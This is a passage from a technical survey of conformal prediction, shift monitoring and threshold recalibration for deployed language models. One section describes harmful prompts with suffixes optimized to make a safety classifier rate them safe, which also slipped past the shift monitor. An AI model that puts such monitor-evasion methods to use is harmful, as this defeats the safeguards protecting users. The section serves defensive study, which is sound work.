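The best possible rate comes from a simple method that Gui and colleagues call truncation. The system uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next case could break the limit. If one more error would be too many, it returns the full set, and if one more success would leave too few errors, it returns the empty set. When β is below 1/2, chance deviations eventually stay well inside the limit, so truncation rarely has to replace the ordinary set. Direct tracking with steps that shrink as t^(−(1−β)) meets the same kind of limit at a cost of T^((1+β)/2).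 For β = 1/2, this is T^0.75, compared with T^0.5 for truncation. In simulations with 250,000 cases, truncation also had the lower cost for all three values of β tested.

These rates apply only to stable data, and truncation can respond badly to a shift. Suppose a system has seen 10,000 stable cases and has a limit of 0.5√T, which allows about 50 excess errors. If the miss rate then jumps to 30%, the threshold hardly moves, because the old scores far outnumber the new ones. The system reaches that limit in about 250 cases. After that, it has to return the full set about two-thirds of the time to keep its average miss rate within the limit. In the same example, ACI made only about 13 excess errors before reaching a better level. If the model failed completely, truncation would allow 55 errors in a row, or 111 if the system had previously made as few errors as the limit permits. Gui and colleagues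 leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while enforcing such a limit.

The result is more favorable for deferral systems, which need no lower limit on the number of errors. Gui and colleagues report that when the upper and lower limits differ, the weaker one determines how fast the penalty grows. Without a lower limit, the penalty grows only as √T, however tight the upper limit is.

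### A quota that holds at every moment

The tightest upper limit that Liu studies never lets the running error rate exceed α. At α = 0.1, the system may have made at most one error after 10 cases, two after 20, and so on, whatever the data. Liu motivates this with a factory inspection in which each missed fault needs an immediate correction and the budget pays for one more correction every ten parts, so a lower error rate later would not fund a correction needed now. Because no error is allowed before the tenth case, the first nine prediction sets must include every possible outcome.

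A simple guard enforces the quota by returning the full set whenever another error would exceed it. If calibration is otherwise perfect, a random-walk approximation gives about 240 full sets in the first 10,000 cases, or 2.4%, and this share keeps falling as the deployment continues. The guard also works when the data shift, provided the operator learns each outcome before the next case, but the system may then have to return the full set far more often.

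Liu shows that planning ahead can reduce the extra size of the prediction sets compared with an ideal method that has no quota. He assumes stable data in which set size and miss rate are related by a smooth curve. A method can keep some of its error allowance in reserve, but unused errors mean that its sets were larger than necessary. If the reserve is too small, the method has to change its miss rate sharply and often, which also makes the sets larger on average. The best compromise is a reserve of about T^(1/3), and the largest expected extra size up to case T then grows at the same rate. If the operator cares only about the total at a known end date, the method can be set to use up its allowance by then, and the extra size grows only like log T.

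In Liu's experiments with California house prices, unguarded ACI exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 errors. The guard removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average for one model and 4.1% longer for the other. The method with a reserve produced intervals 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than guarded ACI. These runs used random orderings of a fixed test set, so they show how much the quota lengthens intervals without any distribution shift.

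Even this quota doesn't prevent long runs, because unused errors carry over. After 1,000 error-free cases, the quota allows 111 errors in a row, and after 10,000 it allows 1,111. Liu's method with a reserve limits these runs to 15 and 28 because it never lets the reserve exceed a slowly rising maximum. It uses up spare errors by returning smaller sets, and if necessary an empty one. A deferral system has no reason to make errors on purpose, so it can discard the unused allowance instead, as a cap on ACI's working level does.

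## How can a monitor tell that a shift is doing harm and that it is time to recalibrate?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the threshold after every outcome, which makes coverage less steady when the data are stable. An operator can instead keep the threshold fixed until a monitor finds evidence of a harmful shift, a change in the data that raises the system's error rate above a stated tolerance. The monitor should detect such shifts quickly and rarely raise false alarms, even if the operator checks it after every case for years.

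### Why ordinary tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. Repeating the test raises the probability of at least one false alarm, which reaches 64% after 20 independent tests. The probability rises more slowly when the tests share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

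*Who Drifted* (2026) reports false alarms in monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A standard test on a rolling window of grades, repeated after each new grade, raised an alarm on 75% of the stable streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 supposed detections on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change.

Dividing the 5% among all the checks restores control. But *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that a method built for continuous monitoring gives tighter bounds, because it accounts for the data that successive checks share.

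### Betting against a 10% error rate

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the operator checks it. One way to build such a test is an imaginary bet against the claim that each case has at most a 10% chance of error, whatever happened before. The stake starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 3, and each success multiplies it by 7/9, or about 0.78. If the chance of error is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is

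0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the chance is lower, the stake shrinks on average. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20.

If the claim is true, the bettor's expected final stake is at most 1, even if they stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected stake would exceed 20 × 5% = 1. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the general method, which is to multiply together nonnegative numbers that each have an expected value of at most 1 under the claim, given the past, and to raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/δ for a false-alarm rate of at most δ.

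The multipliers 3 and 7/9 are the ratios 30%/10% and 70%/90%. They give the fastest growth if the true error rate is 30%, but they can miss smaller increases because the stake tends to shrink when the error rate is below about 19%. To cover a range of increases, the operator can split the initial stake equally among, say, ten bets, each designed for a different error rate. The total is still a fair bet, and the alarm comes at the latest when one of the ten has grown 200-fold.

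### How long detection takes

At an error rate of 30%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154

per case. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 20 labeled outcomes, including 6 errors. Three errors in a row at the start are enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Splitting the stake ten ways adds up to 15 outcomes.

Small changes in a low error rate take far longer to detect. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the best multipliers are 2 for an error and 0.98/0.99 for a success. The logarithm then grows by only 0.0039 per case, so detection takes about 765 outcomes, including 15 errors.

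These figures assume that the bet starts when the shift does. If the system first handles 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the stake designed for 30% shrinks to about e^−116, and after the shift that stake needs nearly 800 cases to reach 20. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new bet at every case and adding up all the stakes. Its guarantee is weaker, namely that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases when the alarm level is c. With c = 10,000, detecting the rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 outcomes, including 18 errors, which is 12 more than usual. ACI made about 13 excess errors in adjusting to the same shift, so waiting for an alarm leads to about as many excess errors here as adjusting continuously.

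Controlling false alarms can slow detection a little. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms on stable streams, but its detection delay was 20% longer. Two older detectors, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms on stable data at every setting tried. But betting tests can also be faster. In a simulation in *Who Drifted*, the betting test detected a change after 120 outcomes, while an older method tuned to control false alarms needed 295.

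### Comparing deployment with the past

The bet above used a fixed limit of 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead compare the error rate in deployment with the rate before it, which the operator can only estimate. Their test raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the earlier error rate + tolerance.

The upper bound comes from a labeled sample collected before deployment. The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, so it comes from a confidence sequence. One way to get it is to run a separate bet against every possible error rate, discard each rate whose bet reaches the alarm level, and take the smallest rate left. The false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of failing, so if each chance is 2.5%, it is at most 5%.

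With 1,000 labeled cases, the upper bound in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With the same margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line in the running example would be 17.5%. A shift that raises the error rate to 15% would be within the tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on distorted images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it images with motion blur, a zigzag line or a displaced digit, using a tolerance of 10 points. Only displacement was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. The visible size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. In a second experiment, they monitored the miscoverage of prediction sets for photographs with three levels of artificial fog. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest fog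 consistently caused alarms.

The test assumes independent cases but allows their distribution to keep changing. When the distribution changes, the test tracks the average error rate since deployment began, so it reacts slowly after a long period of low error. If the error rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 cases at 10%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that starting a separate test at every case turns the method into a change detector, though the only guarantee is again on the average time to a false alarm.

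### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from the input. On labeled data from before deployment, they choose a cutoff that flags as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags rare. In deployment, they track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm when that share rises too far.

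The method assumes that false flags do not make up a larger share of all cases after deployment than before. Under that assumption, a large enough rise in flags must come from real errors. To see whether the assumption is plausible, Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four tabular datasets after removing most examples of one kind of case, then gradually brought those cases back. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they still flagged 40% to 90% of high-error cases. False flags almost always stayed below 25% of all flags, though they sometimes reached 40%.

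This assumption only protects against false alarms. The second model's input is limited to the questions, so if a new tax law changes just the answers, the share of flags stays the same and no alarm goes off.

A few labels at each step make this assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model produce synthetic labels for many cases and correct them with a few true ones. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

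synthetic error rate on the unlabeled cases + true error rate on the labeled cases − synthetic error rate on the labeled cases.

Suppose the labeling model finds errors in 12% of 1,000 unlabeled cases and in 10% of 50 labeled cases, where the true error rate is 20%. The estimated error rate is then 12 + 20 − 10 = 22%. This estimate is right on average however bad the labeling model is, because the model's two error rates cancel out on average. But the labeled and unlabeled cases must come from the same distribution, and they don't if the system's own choices determine which outcomes are observed.

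A good labeling model makes the estimate more precise. If the true error rate is 10% and the model is wrong about 4% of cases, with its mistakes split evenly between the two directions, then 50 true labels and 1,000 synthetic ones give about as precise an estimate as 100 true labels. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee. They report that monitoring is faster and more accurate than with existing methods in image classification, telecommunications and the grading of language models.

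### Alarms for any change in the scores

Conformal test martingales use the same betting idea to test exchangeability itself. For each new case, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, roughly the share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this, for example by multiplying its stake by 1.5 − p after each case, a factor that averages 1 if the p-values are uniform. A p-value of 0.05 raises the stake by 45%, so a series of unusually high scores soon sets off the alarm.

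Such a monitor also reacts to harmless changes. If all the traffic in the running example became easy, the miss rate would fall to 5%, but the alarm would still go off eventually. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by reweighting the calibration scores. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When that martingale detects a change, the system starts estimating likelihood-ratio weights and computing weighted p-values from them. The main monitor then tests whether the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct. It raises no alarm as long as reweighting works. The input monitor needs no labels, but the main one does, because it uses the score of each correct answer.

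When slightly brightened photographs were mixed into a stream of clean ones, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted one also raised an alarm when heavily brightened photographs made up 70% of the stream. The two monitors also help identify the cause. If only the main one raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the relation between inputs and answers has changed. If both do, they conclude that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. This diagnosis could be wrong when both kinds of change happen together, for instance when a new tax law also brings in new users.

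At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the martingales took on average 115 to 192 cases to raise an alarm on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with a tolerance of zero, took 475 to 813. That test reacts only to a rise in the miss rate, and it uses some of the data to estimate the earlier rate. When both methods instead controlled the average time to a false alarm, the difference was much smaller. The martingales took 102 to 157 cases, and the other test took 111 to 193.

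### A monitor that never stopped raising alarms

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal test martingale to monitor a system that continually corrects a fixed model's forecasts. They tested three versions of the system on five real data streams, including weather and road traffic, with three forecasting models and three random seeds each. Each of the 135 runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs with any alarm would have been at most about 7 at a 5% false-alarm rate. Nobody had added errors to these streams, but their distributions may have drifted, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

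The monitoring software worked as intended on exchangeable simulated scores, raising an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. But when Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs raised alarms. The corrections kept changing the scores that the monitor read, so those scores were not exchangeable even though the data were stable. Other anytime-valid detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

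The system's response to the alarms did more damage than the alarms themselves. After each alarm, the system made its corrections more sensitive to new data and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, this made one model's error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. For the other two models, the corrections became unstable in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the instability to the partial reset.

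The bet against a 10% error rate has a similar weakness. Its guarantee requires the chance of error to stay at or below 10% whatever happened before. Clustered errors violate this condition, even if they average 10% over the whole deployment. An operator should therefore run the complete system on stable data before relying on its monitor, and choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false.

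### What to do after an alarm

By the time the alarm goes off, the calibration set contains mostly outdated cases. Liang and colleagues' algorithm, DriftOCP, discards the whole set. It then divides the new cases into rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on, and computes the threshold for each round from the scores in the round before. The first three cases after an alarm still use the old threshold, because no new scores are available yet.

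Within each round, DriftOCP looks for stretches with too many or too few misses. After each case, it considers every stretch of the current round that ends there and computes

|number of misses − α × length| / √length.

It raises an alarm if this value exceeds a limit for any of these stretches. It checks different starting points because too few misses in an earlier period could otherwise offset too many in a later one.

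In each round, DriftOCP picks the threshold whose miss rate on the previous round is closest to α. This is not cautious enough when there are few scores. The table shows the average coverage for α = 0.1 if the data are stable after the alarm and the algorithm takes the lowest threshold that qualifies.

| Cases after the alarm | Scores behind the threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4–12 | 3 | 75% |
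| 13–39 | 9 | 80% |
| 40–120 | 27 | 86% |
| 121–363 | 81 | 89% |

A deferral system can do better with the ordinary conformal formula, which returns the full set until there are nine new scores. Until then the system defers, so it defers on at least nine cases, and people can supply the answers for recalibration. After that, average coverage is at least 90%, although the threshold remains noisy until the calibration set has grown. If the alarm was false, the system defers more than necessary for a short period.

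DriftOCP also discards the cases that set off the alarm, even though many of them came after the shift. Keeping them would speed up recalibration, but they contain more errors than usual, or the alarm would not have gone off. They would therefore tend to make the new threshold too cautious, though that may be acceptable for a while.

Liang and colleagues prove that with N abrupt changes in T cases, DriftOCP's regret grows at the optimal rate of √((N+1)T). For gradual drift, it grows like

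√T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where V adds up how much the distribution of scores changes from each case to the next. If V is 1 over 10,000 cases, this comes to about 560, or an average gap of 5.6 percentage points between coverage and the target. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this rate is optimal too. Both results require a correct answer after every prediction.

The theorem sets the alarm limit at 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the case at which the current round began. For a round that starts shortly before case 10,000, the system would have to miss about 7,500 cases in a row before the alarm went off. In practice, an operator would have to choose a much lower limit, for instance by simulation, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover a lower limit.

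Repeated recalibration also uses up the error budget. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated a system that recalibrated 100 times, allowing a 5% chance of failure each time. The probability of at least one alarm or failed guarantee was 99%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can give each new monitor a smaller share of the budget. If the shares shrink with the square of the number of recalibrations, the first monitor is allowed about a 3% chance of failure and the tenth about 0.03%. The tenth then needs about 53 outcomes instead of 20 to detect the rise from 10% to 30%. The operator can instead keep a single bet running across all recalibrations, which kept the false-alarm rate within its budget in the simulations.

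### A test on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested alarms and reweighting separately on four safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model. Each of the 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Without using labels, the monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first scores in the stream. Leong set the alarm limit using 50 simulated streams without a shift.

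Every shifted stream set off an alarm. In 86.8% of cases, the alarm came after the shift and a paired stream without a shift did not set one off. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But the prompts were harmless before the shift and mostly harmful after it, so the alarm shows only that the traffic changed. A classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would also have set it off.

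The monitor did worse when the classifier was confidently wrong. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimized to make one classifier, DeBERTa, rate them as safe. The monitor on that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 streams, because most of them received the same low scores as harmless prompts. The monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Leong recommends using representative traffic to set the alarm limit.

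Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers because the model that estimated the weights could distinguish old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration case the minimum weight of 0.1, so the weights were all equal and corrected nothing. Equal weights also gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

The system could have deferred here, but Leong's implementation gives each new prompt a fixed weight of 1. The 300 calibration weights add up to 30, so the new prompt's share is about 3%, too little to produce a full set. If the implementation used the prompt's estimated weight instead, a prompt that the model identified as new would reach the cap of 10 and have a share of 25%, and the system would defer.

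Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights made reweighting more effective. On the real attempts to get around safeguards, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the system would have abstained, so some of this gain may come from sets that contained both answers. He also points out that every calibration prompt was labeled "harmless" and every prompt after the shift was labeled "harmful". Because the labels changed along with the inputs, these figures don't measure how well reweighting handles a pure covariate shift. An operator whose calibration data contains no harmful prompts needs labeled examples of them before trusting any reweighting.

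## Does an abstention threshold survive an update to the language model?

When a provider replaces a language model, users may keep asking the same questions. Every likelihood-ratio weight then equals 1, so reweighting returns the old threshold, and a monitor that checks only the inputs detects no change. But the calibration scores come from the old model, so the old threshold loses its guarantee, even if the new model is better.

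Suppose an operator uses ten questions to set a cutoff on the model's confidence, with a target acted-and-wrong rate of 20%, which permits one wrong answer among the ten. The provider then updates the model.

| Question | Old confidence | Old answer | New confidence | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.99 | right |
| 3 | 0.92 | right | 0.98 | right |
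| 4 | 0.90 | right | 0.97 | right |
| 5 | 0.86 | wrong | 0.96 | right |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | 0.95 | wrong |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 0.93 | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.91 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 0.89 | right |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.88 | wrong |

The old model needs a cutoff of 0.71, at which it answers the first seven of ten questions, one of them wrongly, and abstains on the rest. The new model has the same 70% accuracy over all ten questions, but its confidence scores are higher throughout. With the same cutoff it answers all ten, three of them wrongly, so the acted-and-wrong rate rises from 10% to 30%. Comparing the models' accuracy wouldn't reveal this increase. Raising the cutoff to 0.92 restores the earlier result of seven answers and one error.

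### Fine-tuning and preference training

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five open models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on one task after another. They checked whether prediction sets that used thresholds from an earlier version of the model still reached 90% coverage. Over seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. Coverage fell most, by 33 points, for Llama-3 8B on a mixed sequence, where its accuracy fell by 8 points. Ten standard methods for preserving a model's earlier abilities reduced the loss of accuracy on that sequence, but coverage still fell by 23 to 30 points.

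Their most dramatic example is less convincing. After one round of training on movie reviews, Pythia-1.4B's coverage on a language-inference task dropped from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy hardly changed. But the model started with 30% accuracy on a task with three possible answers, which is no better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. By the end of the sequence, coverage on the same task had risen to 100%, so an old threshold can also become too cautious.

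The shift in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss for this model, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%. The 89% partly follows from the definition of coverage, which is the share of scores at or below the threshold. Measuring the shift also requires the correct answers, and an operator who has those can recalibrate directly.

Preference training can distort confidence too. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that further training made the match clearly worse. Training can also improve calibration. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with a penalty for diverging from the original model, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted data fell from 0.289 to 0.126. A better-calibrated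 model still needs a new cutoff, because a confidence of 0.9 now corresponds to a different accuracy.

The training method also affects which cutoffs are available. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three reinforcement-learning methods on competition mathematics. After calibration, the models trained with all three methods kept their error rates within the target. But one model stated its confidence in words, using only a few distinct levels, so its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed. An operator who switches to such a model may have to choose between a cutoff that is too lax and one that is much stricter than necessary.

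### Changes outside the weights

Changing the prompt can raise the error rate as much as changing the model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated an abstention threshold for Qwen3-4B on school science questions, with a target of 10% errors among its answers. With the original prompt, 7.3% of answers were wrong, but this rose to 20.3% when they asked the model to reason step by step and kept the same threshold. Recalibration lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect.

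The reasoning prompt also raised the system's abstention rate from 13% of questions to 33%. An operator who watched only that rate would have thought the system had become more careful. Salem and colleagues attribute the errors to less concentrated probabilities, but that would explain only the extra abstentions, not why a larger share of the remaining answers were wrong.

Providers and operators often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Salem and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for three models at each precision, and the average error rate among answers stayed below 10% every time. But the share of questions that Gemma-3-4B answered fell from 29% to 6%. Salem and colleagues never applied the old threshold to a compressed model, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked.

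Changes behind an interface are harder to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of several Claude models on programming tasks. A database function written with Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure. The output format sometimes changed between named versions, and one model wrapped its results in extra data. Such a change can disrupt an abstention system even if the answers are as good as before, because the software that reads or grades them may no longer recognize them.

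An old threshold can also survive. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated limits on an agent's tool calls with three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth, which had different tools and a different environment. The error rate stayed within the allowed 2% in all 24 combinations of model and tool set. No theorem guaranteed this result, so an operator couldn't have relied on it without testing it.

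None of these experiments sets a threshold on one commercial release and tests it on the next. The fine-tuning results of Shihab and colleagues come closest, but their models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The results show that an update can ruin a threshold, but not how often a provider's updates do.

### Calibration questions in the training data

An operator can recalibrate by running the new model on the old calibration questions, as long as the new model hasn't seen them in training. If it has, it will do better on them than on new questions, so the calibration scores are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. Suppose half of a large calibration set has leaked and the model answers that half correctly. All the errors then come from the other half, so a cutoff that seems to give a 10% acted-and-wrong rate allows 20% on new questions. In general, the true rate can reach the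 target rate α divided by the share of calibration questions that did not leak.

Calibration questions can leak into the model's training data by accident. They may come from a public benchmark, or the operator may fine-tune the model on logs that contain them. An operator who sends private questions to a provider's interface also depends on the provider's promise not to train on them. Choosing among candidate models by their results on the calibration set causes a milder form of the same bias.

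The operator can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the error rates on the old and new sets. If the error rate is 20% rather than 10%, 100 new questions will produce about 20 errors instead of 10, which is usually enough to notice. The new questions have to be as difficult as the old ones, or the comparison will be misleading.

### What recalibration costs

Recalibration needs no new labels for multiple-choice questions and others with a fixed answer key. The operator runs the new model on the old questions and computes the threshold from the new scores. Shihab and colleagues did this with 200 stored questions per task, which reduced the largest loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8. The remaining loss was 4.8 points with 50 questions and 0.6 with 1,000. These losses are close to the chance variation in a single threshold's coverage, so recalibration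 seems to have removed the effect of the update.

They also found that each task needs its own threshold. A single threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, and a threshold calibrated only on the latest task left one of 12.8 points.

Free-text answers take more work. Dong and Shinnou define an error by comparing the model's own response with a reference answer, so each old grade applies to a specific old response. The grade still holds if the new response means the same thing, but someone has to judge whether it does. For an agent, the operator may have to run whole tasks again.

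Grading can stop early under the scalar rule, which depends only on wrong answers above the cutoff. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the operator can grade the new responses from most to least confident, stop at the tenth wrong one, and set the cutoff just above its confidence. In the ten-question example, the second wrong answer is number 8, so the last two don't need grading.

Collecting a fresh calibration set takes the most work of the options, but it is necessary if the old questions have leaked or users now ask about other things. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a different collection of questions, 25 labels from that collection were too few to certify any threshold. With 50 labels the model answered 28% of questions, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%. They certified, with 95% confidence, the error rate among the questions the model answered, so a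 guarantee that holds only on average would need fewer labels.

An operator with few labels can start from a small calibration set and let adaptive conformal inference (ACI) correct the threshold if outcomes arrive promptly. The new model should still rescore the questions first. In the ten-question example, the strictest cutoff that the old scores can produce is 0.87, and the new model is more confident than that on every question. If ACI requires a stricter cutoff, the system abstains on everything. Without rescoring, ACI would therefore have to alternate between answering all questions and answering none, whatever the model's confidence.

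Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports that in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, a fixed threshold missed its target, and so did ACI at all seven step sizes. However, the ACI update as printed lowers the confidence cutoff after an error, which makes the system answer more. If the experiments used that formula, they provide little evidence about ACI. The comparison also judges ACI by the error rate among answers, while the update controls the acted-and-wrong rate.

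Some models learn continuously, so no version lasts long enough to calibrate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) certifies thresholds for such models with betting tests like those used for monitoring. The tests remain valid if each change to the model depends only on past cases. To guarantee the error rate among the answers given, the method also requires a limit on how far the safe threshold moves within each period. The operator must set this limit in advance, and a provider's sudden update could easily exceed it.

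The safest option is to run both models for a while. The old model keeps making the decisions with its own threshold, and the new one answers the same questions without acting. This doubles the computing, but the questions are current, and both models can be graded with the same fixed answer key. Free-text responses have to be graded separately for each model. The method also requires the provider to keep the old version available. It works less well for agents, because nobody sees the results of actions the new model didn't take.

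### SHIFT-JEV

The most detailed procedure for updating a model together with its threshold is SHIFT-JEV, which Saeed and colleagues published in October 2026. It is for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. When labeled cases of a new kind arrive, the operator trains the model further on them. The procedure then determines whether to keep the update and certifies a threshold for the new kind of case, which Saeed and colleagues call a regime.

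A small statistical model first estimates the risk of error from signals such as the top probability, its lead over the second option and the number of options. The procedure uses half of the calibration cases to fit this model and propose thresholds, and the other half to test the thresholds from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if the 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered cases is below α, and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it tests. The probability of this is at most 10%, without any need to divide the 10% among the candidates.

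The certificate bounds the share of wrong answers within one regime at α, with 90% confidence. It applies to a fixed model and to new cases that are exchangeable with that regime's calibration cases. It does not cover kinds of input without calibration data, or routing errors, which can occur because the system estimates each input's regime from its distance to earlier examples.

To decide on an update, the procedure compares the new model with the current one on 80 held-out cases. It counts the cases that only the new model gets right and those that only the current model gets right, and accepts the update only if a sign test on these counts gives a p-value below 0.10. If the counts are 12 and 6, the new model's accuracy is 7.5 points higher, but the p-value is 0.12, so the procedure rejects the update. It also rejects an update that lowers accuracy on stored cases from earlier regimes by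 more than 5 points. The procedure tests two candidates, one from halfway through training and one from the end, so the chance of accepting a useless update is at most 20%.

This gate checks only accuracy, so it can accept an update that makes the old threshold unreliable. Certifying a new threshold afterwards, on 160 other cases, protects against this. The published pseudocode certifies a new threshold only for the newly added regime. But an accepted update changes the scores in every regime, so the operator should recertify all of them.

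Saeed and colleagues first tested abstention on nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs of each model, giving 27 tests per model. Their target was a 10% error rate among answers.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over target | Qwen3-4B: tests over target |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal sets, answer if single | 14 | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 |
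| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 6 |

The conformal sets are not designed to control the error rate among answers, so their result is unsurprising. SHIFT-JEV answered 33% of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 60% with the larger one. At a target of 5%, it certified no threshold in five of six runs and abstained on every question in those five.

They then updated the models on three new regimes, with a control stage in between that contained nothing new to learn. For the smaller model, every gate decision was correct. Average accuracy reached 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. Most of this gain came from the training itself, since removing the gate lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. For the larger model, the gate rejected the update on financial news in all three runs because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to prove with 80 cases. The model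 finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the other methods.

The results for the new thresholds come from one run per model, again with a 10% target.

| Regime | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: errors among answers | 4B: answered | 4B: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Banking questions | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial news | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
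| General requests | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |

The 11.6% could be chance if the true rate is 10%, and the 40% is two wrong answers out of five. But the 27.3% is 6 errors in 22 answers, which would be unlikely at a true rate of 10%. This may be a routing error, in which the system mistook a few financial news inputs for another regime and applied that regime's threshold. Certifying a threshold at this target takes at least 22 calibration answers, or 14% of the 160 cases, and both models answered a far smaller share of financial news.

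### When to withdraw the old threshold

A threshold applies only to the configuration it was calibrated for, which includes the model version, its numerical precision, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the formula for the confidence value. If any of these changes, the operator should withdraw the old threshold before the new configuration makes its first decision. *Recursive Governance* (2026) similarly proposes suspending an agent when its model version changes, until it passes validation again. The operator can still use the old threshold with the old configuration while that configuration remains available.

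The release could then go as follows:

1. Run the new configuration on the stored calibration questions and grade any free-text answers again. Add some newly written questions to check for leakage.
2. Measure the new model's overall error rate. If it is above the target, the lower bound on abstention from the first section shows whether the model can be useful at all. In one of Kotte's extraction tasks, with a 10% target, a model with 72 billion parameters would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and one with 3 billion on at least 35.6%.
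3. Compute a separate threshold for each task. If no threshold meets the target, keep the old configuration or defer every case.
4. Restart the monitor and reset ACI's working level when the new model takes over. Otherwise a level that rose during a long easy period would allow the new model a longer run of errors.

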